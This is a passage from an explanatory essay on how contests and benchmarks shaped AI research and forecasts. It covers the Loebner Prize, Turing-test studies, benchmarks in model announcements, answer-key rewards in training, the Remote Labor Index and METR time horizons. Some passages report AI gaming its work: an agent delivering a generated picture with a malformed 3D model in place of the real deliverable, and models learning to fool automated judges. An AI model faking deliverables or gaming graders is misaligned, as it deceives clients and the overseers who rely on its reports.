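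The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the contest rewarded tricks because real conversation was far beyond any program of the time. He imagined a prize for flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day. It would have gone to whoever attached the best springs to their feet, and later winners would have built bigger springs. By contrast, the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight worked well in the twentieth century because its goal was only just out of reach.

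Marvin Minsky was blunter, and in 1995 he called Loebner's contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to end it. Loebner replied that the contest would end when somebody won the main prize, so Minsky's offer made him a co-sponsor.

Shieber's prediction about springs was nearly right. The program Mitsuku, which won five times between 2013 and 2019, matched the user's words to a huge collection of hand-written patterns. Its author wrote them in the same language used for the program that won in 2000. Most entrants were hobbyists or small companies. The last contest was in 2019, and nobody ever won the $100,000.

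Language models then passed a version of the test without being trained for it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which they thought was the person. These are the shares of conversations in which they picked the machine.

| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
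| LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, as a baseline without the persona | 21% |

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, which its researchers had expected to be harder for a model. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. There were too few games to rule out a moderate advantage for the judges, but the scores suggest that the result isn't limited to English.

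Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, disagree that models have passed. They followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. They used GPT-4, an older model, so both results may be right.

### Spectacle, cost or small steps?

A lack of spectacle is a weak explanation for the neglect of conversation. The Loebner Prize had the audience, press coverage, large prize and human opponents that supposedly made chess attractive, though it lacked a world champion and a company like IBM. In June 2014, at an event in London, a program fooled a third of the judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. It made headlines around the world, but few researchers followed its example.

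The difficulty of scoring explains more. Volz and Naujoks reviewed the competitions at a 2019 conference on games and found that most used the game's own score. One exception was a prize for programs that play a shooting game as a person would. Volz and Naujoks left this kind of believability out of their own proposed benchmarks because it is hard to measure automatically.

The Turing test is just as awkward. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a program fools 55% of judges instead of 50%. For the usual 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of conversations needed with each version is about

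2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

Testing both versions at five minutes per test would take more than 260 hours of judges' time. DARPA's speech researchers, by contrast, could rerun their 300 sentences whenever they liked.

Money would not have solved the problem, however. Jones and Bergen paid for a careful test, and ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, did about as well as GPT-4o. GPT-4o was far better at conversation, but it wasn't pretending to be human. A researcher in 1995 who made a program understand twice as many sentences could have seen no gain in the Loebner rankings, and might even have lost to a program with better jokes. The contest lacked a score that rises in small steps as the underlying ability improves, which seems to be the best explanation of why it influenced so little research.

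The Computer History Museum offers the cultural explanation that AI's founders valued logic and mathematics above social and emotional forms of intelligence. This may help explain the prestige of chess in the 1950s. But Turing, as much a founder as anyone, chose conversation as the test of a thinking machine.

Chat models acquired their conversational skill mainly by learning to predict the next word of a text. This task has no audience or opponent, but it does have a score called *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A computer can calculate perplexity on any text without human help, and it reveals tiny improvements. Bakhtin and colleagues published it for three versions of Cicero's language model, along with experts' opinions of the messages each version wrote in 126 situations.

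| What the model could see | Perplexity | Messages that fitted the board | High-quality messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 8.02 | 62% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 7.94 | 84% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and planned moves | 7.70 | 87% | 37% |

Perplexity, which is easy to compute, put the three versions in the same order as the experts did. But it improved by only 4%, while the share of high-quality messages rose by about 80%. Researchers could use next-word prediction to guide improvements, but they still needed people to judge how good the conversation had become. Preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers, later turned some of those judgments into a score as well.

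The 2021 prediction that cooperative intelligence would not emerge as a by-product of other research now looks partly wrong. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* tested language models with 1,152 people in games where each player gains by letting the other down. People normally cooperate less with machines than with one another, but they cooperated with a model told to be fair about as much as with a person, even though it sometimes broke its promises, as people do. Models told to be selfish, or simply to cooperate, did not get as much cooperation.

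## What do AI developers measure and announce today?

Anyone with an answer key can score a mathematics test, whereas researchers struggled to score conversation. Every answer in AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, is a whole number from 0 to 999. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that AIME 2025 was the most popular benchmark in the announcements of new AI models it studied, appearing in 46.8% of them.

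### The scores in the announcements

Baack and colleagues reviewed the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, released in 2025. Developers cited at least one benchmark for 112 of the models, and 231 different benchmarks in all. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed they measured, sometimes putting one benchmark under several subjects. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' published percentages.

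| Subject | Benchmarks, out of 231 | Among the 15 most popular |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51 (22%) | 10 |
| Understanding pictures, sound or video | 46 (20%) | 2 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 45 (19%) | 6 |
| Coding | 25 (11%) | 3 |
| Using software tools | 13 (6%) | 0 |
| Planning in several steps | 12 (5%) | 0 |
| Writing style | 2 (1%) | 0 |

The last column makes mathematics look more dominant than it is. The ten benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology by the study's breakdown. Only four of the 15 benchmarks consist entirely of mathematics, compared with three for coding. Some tests of general knowledge also lean towards mathematics. In Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, 41% of the questions are mathematical.

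Developers seldom chose the same tests. Of the benchmarks they cited, 146 appeared in only one developer's announcements, including 89 that appeared for only one model. Even the tenth most common benchmark appeared in about a quarter of the announcements. In the ImageNet years, most vision researchers reported results on the same measure, so readers could compare their programs directly. In 2025 readers often couldn't, and a developer could leave out any test on which a rival did better.

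Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it. In others they called it a reasoning test, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Companies increasingly write the tests as well. They helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, more than half of them from 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* describes how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. Neither organisation disclosed the funding until OpenAI used the test to promote its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

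Developers kept citing Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test, despite its known errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the test's citations in 2025 came after that estimate.

Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in announcements are as much marketing as measurement. Their evidence is good, though one would expect to find marketing in announcements. They left out the longer technical documents that accompany many models, where developers usually report safety tests.

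### Benchmarks and real jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work people do. The researchers sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks and had a language model match each task to occupations and work activities in a US government database. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

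The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematical occupations, which the researchers estimate account for 7.6% of American employment. Very few were in other fields, even those where people do most of their work on computers.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

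Wang and colleagues also sorted the tasks by skill. Benchmark designers focused on getting information and working with computers, and largely neglected interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

The researchers attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark designers favour tasks they can specify in a short instruction and verify easily. Jason Wei explains the popularity of benchmarks in a similar way, but the researchers support their explanation with a large count of tasks. The count doesn't rule out a simpler cause, though. Most people who build AI benchmarks are programmers, and they may test programming because they know it best.

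The study also counts tasks without measuring each benchmark's influence, so an obscure benchmark can count as much as one that every developer reports. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better programming can speed up other kinds of work. The figures are therefore good evidence of what benchmarks contain, but weaker evidence of which jobs AI will be able to do.

*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) draws on surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses of language models: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, organising data, generating text and finding information. It finds well-matched benchmarks for four of them.

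### Why a cheap check attracts effort twice

A developer can use an automatic check to score a finished model, and also to reward the model during training. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 40. The model tries eight times and gets 40 twice. A program compares each answer with the key and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.25. In a common form of training, the computer then works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the average:

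advantage = reward − average reward.

The two right attempts get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and the six wrong ones get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it did in the right attempts and less likely to write what it did in the wrong ones. Nobody has to write out a solution or read the attempts. If the model later succeeds six times out of eight, the same program measures a rise in accuracy from 25% to 75%.

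Once all eight of a model's attempts at a question are right, each attempt's advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question. Developers then need harder questions for training, just as they need harder benchmarks to tell the best models apart.

Marketing plans can't be graded against an answer key. If one round of training includes eight attempts at each of 1,000 assignments, people would need 2,000 hours to judge the 8,000 plans at 15 minutes each. Developers can use another model as the judge, but the model in training may then learn to write plans that score higher without being better.

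This double use helps explain why developers would keep putting effort into checkable tasks even without publicity. Each new set of checkable problems can serve as training material, a test or both, while a set of marketing assignments is expensive to use for either. But a model graded against an answer key earns the full reward even if it reaches 40 by faulty reasoning.

### Mathematics as the new showcase

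A proof checker removes that weakness by testing every step. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the gold-medal models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and people graded them. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs of famous conjectures that were far too long for people to grade.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds, or "blow up", when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

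The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof also used. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to read them all, because the part of Lean that checks the steps is small enough for experts to inspect.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. The exact statement mattered for Navier–Stokes because OpenAI's proof relied on an outside force. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a proof of blow-up without an outside force.

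Smaller results can include a number that lets people see the improvement without following the proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model the company has since updated, includes a result about gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that figure to 240, and with the model's help it fell to 186.

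Developers now advertise showcase milestones alongside benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with a list that includes solving two open problems in black hole physics and putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. One reason may be that older benchmarks leave little room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

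Like chess matches, the proofs are showcase milestones with fixed rules and a definite result. Unlike a win at chess, a proof is also useful to others in the field, who can build on it.

There is little sign yet that the proofs, the most impressive mathematical showcases so far, have brought in prize money or investment. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each for solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, but its long-standing rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years. According to 24/7 Wall St. (2026), an index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, though investors had other worries and the shares might have fallen further without the proofs.

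### Agents that use tools

Of the 43 agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues list, 40 date from 2024 or later, so critics who say that developers neglect agentic tasks had a stronger case before 2024. In Baack and colleagues' data, all 12 benchmarks for multi-step planning came out in 2025. Developers also cited agentic tests more often as that year went on, and mathematics and coding tests less often.

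Some of these tests are already nearly saturated. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from a software project and asks it to change the code, then runs tests to check whether the bug is fixed. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version, by June 2026. It also scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, in which an agent operates a desktop computer.

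Researchers have responded with harder versions. The scores below come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which compares it with an earlier OpenAI model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a desktop computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Using a computer for difficult tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through typed commands | 37.3% | 57.9% |
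| AutomationBench | Automating professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 90.4% | 91.5% |

OpenAI's choice of tests differs from the pattern of 2025. Of the 40 rows of scores in the announcement's tables, only FrontierMath is purely mathematical, while many involve agents and six concern the model's alignment. None appears to focus on negotiating, persuading or cooperating with people. This is only one company's announcement, but it suggests that agentic tests, unlike social ones, have become central.

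Agentic benchmarks became popular partly because researchers found ways to score them automatically. *JobBench* (2026), which introduces its own benchmark, explains that many test whether an agent reaches a target state. After a task in an online shop, for example, a program can check whether the right item is in the basket.

The same approach works for some conversations. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, describes τ²-Bench Telecom as a test of telephone customer service that requires the agent to use tools. If a program checks only whether the customer's problem was fixed, a rude agent that changes the right setting scores as well as a polite one. A test like this covers only the part of social competence that leaves a checkable result.

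Longer tasks remain harder even in programming. Wang and colleagues broke recorded attempts at the benchmarks into steps and measured how often agents succeeded at tasks of each length. They define an agent's autonomy as the largest number of steps *k* at which its success rate stays at or above a chosen threshold *H*:

autonomy = max {*k* : success rate at *k* steps ≥ *H*}.

A hypothetical agent that succeeds at 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks would have an autonomy of 4 at a threshold of 80%, but only 2 at a threshold of 90%. In the real data, success at software engineering fell sharply as tasks grew longer, despite the effort developers had put into improving it. Many of those attempts came from older models, so the decline is more informative than the success rates themselves.

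### Paid work with human judges

Two benchmarks from 2025 use people to judge the kind of work that customers pay for. In the first, OpenAI's GDPval, experts in the field compare a model's work with samples from professionals. GDPval's public set has only 220 tasks, but it covered more fields and skills than almost any other benchmark in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

Expert judges are expensive, so companies often report scores from GDPval-AA, a variant in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. On the second version of GDPval-AA, the software company Vellum lists 1,853 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 1,824 for Claude Opus 5 and 1,711 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores rank the models but don't measure how often a client would accept their work.

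*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) argues that benchmarks such as GDPval have exaggerated what language models can do and how reliable they are. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, are more positive and expect progress on GDPval and similar tests to correspond to real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a perfect score would not mean AI could take over a whole job.

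The second benchmark is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced. It consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 and over 6,000 hours of professional work in total. But the median is only about 11.5 hours and $200 per project, according to Scale AI.

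An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges compare the result with what a paid professional produced. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the judges consider the AI's work at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement may come from changes in the test's set-up. For the newer models, the testers used better supporting software and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. They also let Fable 5 spend $150 on each project, compared with $50 for most models.

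Individual projects show details that a single rate leaves out. In one, a client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those from earlier AI models, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce a picture from it. Instead, it made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered it with a malformed 3D model.

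That second case helps explain why the index still needs people. The testers built an automated judge, adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on earlier models, and then tried it on two new models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models almost correctly but made the newest ones look two to three times as capable as they were. To spot the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and AI agents are still weak at this kind of computer use. If a developer used such a judge to give rewards in training, fakes like this one could earn rewards, and the model could learn to make more of them. Unreliable automated judging therefore makes open-ended work both expensive to measure and risky to train on.

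### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap is large, since models that can prove famous conjectures still fail most freelance projects. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because the answer depends on how one compares the scores.

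Three models have results on both the Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench that also runs tests on the agent's code. The SWE-bench Pro scores below come from R&D World, and the Remote Labor Index scores come from the Center for AI Safety.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 15.8% |

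Between the first model and the last, the coding score rose by 21.4 percentage points and the freelance score by 9.5, so the gap between them widened from 52.3 points to 64.2. But the freelance score grew more in relative terms, to 2.5 times its starting value, compared with 1.4 times for coding. Comparing the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), may be fairer because a score near 0% or 100% has less room to move. The odds rose by a factor of about 2.8 in both cases, from 1.42 to 4.00 in coding and from 0.067 to 0.188 in freelance work.

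On this measure, the models improved equally fast at the two kinds of work. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Fable 5 had a larger budget on the freelance projects. But the figures are evidence against the idea that progress is limited to tasks that are checked automatically.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the kind of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards expected of people. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. When a colleague tried to automate his own job the previous February, AI failed every task. The two exercises are not directly comparable, because the newer one gives partial credit.

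Hong and colleagues also give Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan some support by observing that AI keeps saturating new benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They attribute this partly to benchmarks often covering only work that is easy to grade. Even freelance projects have a clear brief and a finished product that a judge can inspect. Running a department has neither, so models could be falling further behind at that work without any of these scores showing it.

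### The case for live competitions

Old questions create a different problem, because their answers may be in a model's training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the major language models had detailed knowledge of the contents of standard test datasets. The paper recommends treating a test as compromised as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet.

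Sculley and colleagues propose live competitions as the solution, with independent teams tackling a new problem at the same time and before a deadline. Because nobody has seen the problem before, no team can have trained on it. The organisers then move on to a new one. Other researchers can't repeat exactly the same test later, but Sculley and colleagues consider this an acceptable drawback and think the field should repeat the process rather than the questions.

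OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra contains some of the best evidence that a model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to what it can do with new material. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Because models might have read about older weaknesses, OpenAI built a new version from ones that came to light between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop, because the new weaknesses may also have been harder to exploit. GPT-6 Astra still outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, as better models did on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

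Sculley and colleagues did the work at Kaggle, whose business is running competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they are frank about how often contests go wrong. In one contest, entrants had to find simulated alien signals in radio telescope data. The organisers processed the files in order of their correct answers and forgot to reset the timestamps, so entrants could work out the answers from the time on each file.

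A larger limitation is that their definition of a competition requires an objective way to rank the entries. Fresh questions stop models from relying on remembered answers, but they don't make a marketing plan easier to judge. Organisers could combine the two approaches by commissioning new freelance projects for each contest and paying people to compare the results. That would cost far more than another round of mathematics questions, and it would not give developers the cheap, reliable reward that those questions provide for training the next model.

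## Did contests and benchmarks mislead forecasters?

Forecasters who rely on contests and benchmarks can overrate a success and expect too much too soon, or they can watch the wrong tasks and be surprised by an ability nobody was tracking. There are clear historical cases of the first mistake. Forecasters made their largest errors since 2021 in a third way, by underestimating progress on tasks they were tracking closely.

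### Reading too much into a first success

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon and Allen Newell published the speech the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They also expected that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

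Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had some reason for confidence in their forecasts. With Clifford Shaw they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. But proving textbook theorems was weak evidence about chess, which no program of the time played even moderately well. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 30 years after Simon's deadline. The forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem came true about as late, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program called EQP solved in 1996. Simon's chess forecast is notorious partly because it was easy to check. There was no agreed test for the forecasts about music and psychology, so nobody can say when they came true, or whether they did.

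Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation, described a "fallacy of the first step", in which people see a machine do something badly for the first time and assume that it will soon do it well. Getting from bad to good usually takes much longer than that first step. Driverless cars are a more recent example. In 2012, five years after six vehicles finished DARPA's urban race, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in 2020, in part of one American city.

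Bar-Hillel also made the opposite mistake. In 1960 he argued that no computer could translate "The box was in the pen" reliably, because it would need to know that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. He thought the idea of giving a machine that much general knowledge was hardly worth discussing. Language models have since acquired such knowledge from text and handle sentences like this routinely.

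### What the surveys asked

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. They ran the survey a few months after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Seven of the tasks were games. Several were open-ended, such as writing a school essay or a hit song, but only one, serving a bank's customers by telephone, was plainly social. A few involved looking up facts online, and none required a long stretch of self-directed work. The critics are therefore right that agentic and social abilities were nearly missing from the task list, though the survey also asked about a few whole jobs, including shop work.

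The table gives the year by which the researchers thought there was an even chance of success. The agentic example comes from the 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which had 2,778 respondents.

| Type | Task | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Beat the best players at StarCraft, a strategy video game | 2022 | DeepMind's program outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not clearly the very best |
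| Bounded | Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Done by the end of 2025 |
| Open-ended | Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Chat models could do this by 2023 |
| Open-ended | Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Social | Serve a bank's customers by phone as well as people do | 2024 | No agreed test |
| Social | Work in a shop | 2031 | Not yet due |
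| Agentic | Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | 2028 | Within the ability of coding agents by 2026 |

By far the largest error in the table concerns a mathematics contest with fixed questions and a score. Respondents to the 2023 survey made the same kind of error on a larger scale, as they did not expect an even chance of AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2050. Levent Alpöge and Claude solved one of those problems in November 2026 with a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers were most wrong about the kind of task that critics say gets too much attention. The critics could reply that the attention caused the error, because developers put so much effort into checkable problems that progress was faster than anyone expected. That may be true, but it is different from the complaint that forecasters overlooked something.

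The social and open-ended forecasts are harder to judge, partly because some aren't due yet. In the bank example, chatbots already handle many customer requests, but the survey's standard also requires that they annoy customers no more than a person would, and nobody regularly measures that.

Small changes in wording also changed the forecasts substantially. Grace and colleagues report an even chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, but of automating all jobs within 120 years. If machines could do every task better, the automation of most jobs should follow fairly soon. Respondents may have pictured something like a benchmark when they read "task" and much messier work when they read "job".

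Public contests seem to have had little effect on long-range forecasts. The 2016 survey's forecast of 45 years points to 2061. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reports a late 2019 survey in which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060. Between the two surveys, AlphaZero mastered three board games and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2. Researchers had noticed the quick progress, since they moved up their forecasts for several near-term milestones. Grace's group again got a date of about 2060 in 2022. The date moved to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, which was a product anyone could talk to and not a contest.

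### A public question made of four tests

Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has asked since 2020 when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To count, a single system has to do four things:

1. pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
2. score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
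3. do better than 75% of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT papers in training;
4. explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe its progress in the game. Three of the four tests are bounded tasks, and the fourth is conversation. None of them involves open-ended or agentic work.

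In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick posted that only the Atari game was left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. This count is too generous, because the rules require one system to pass everything. GPT-3 also scored just under 90% on the original schemas and about 78% on a larger, harder set, according to OpenAI.

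The limit on SAT papers is a bigger obstacle. Developers train models on much of the public internet, which contains far more than ten SAT papers, and they rarely publish what they used. A model could therefore be excellent at school mathematics and still not qualify. Developers also have little reason to teach a chat model an Atari game from 1984 under these conditions. A careful forecaster has to predict whether anyone will bother to meet the question's rules, so the forecast date is a poor guide to when AI will be generally capable.

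### What the tournaments found

Forecasters in tournaments give probabilities or scores, so the size of their errors is easier to see. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a prize contest to predict the best result that would be published on each of four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. He reported the outcome in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
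|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something, recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025. They were nearly right about video, and too optimistic about whether programs could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. All four tasks were bounded and automatically marked, yet the forecasts varied in accuracy, so ease of scoring doesn't make progress predictable.

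In a larger tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

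Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
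| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A common way to score a forecast is to square its error. If an event happens, a forecast that gave it probability *p* gets a penalty of (1 − *p*)², from 0 for certainty that it would happen to 1 for certainty that it wouldn't. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' penalty was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, while an uninformed guess of 50% would have received 0.25. A few months earlier, two well-known writers on AI risk had disagreed about the chance of the same event, though both thought it unlikely. Paul Christiano put it at 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

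Four surprises in the same direction are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Still, these forecasters could study the benchmarks and were paid to think about them. Nobody asked them about AI agents running a business or negotiating a contract, so the tournaments can't show whether they would have done even worse on abilities that no benchmark measures.

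### METR's time horizon

Once AI systems score near the maximum on a benchmark, forecasters can no longer use it to track progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to avoid this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person needs for the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the AI itself can work.

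METR first pays skilled programmers to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. AI agents then attempt every task several times. Finally METR fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the length of the task. If *t* is the length, *h* the horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve,

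probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>).

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and *β* is 0.7. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success halve.

| Time a person needs | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is only half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Bar-Hillel's warning applies here too, since an agent that finishes two-hour jobs half the time is still far from doing them reliably. The curve also describes some tasks better than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

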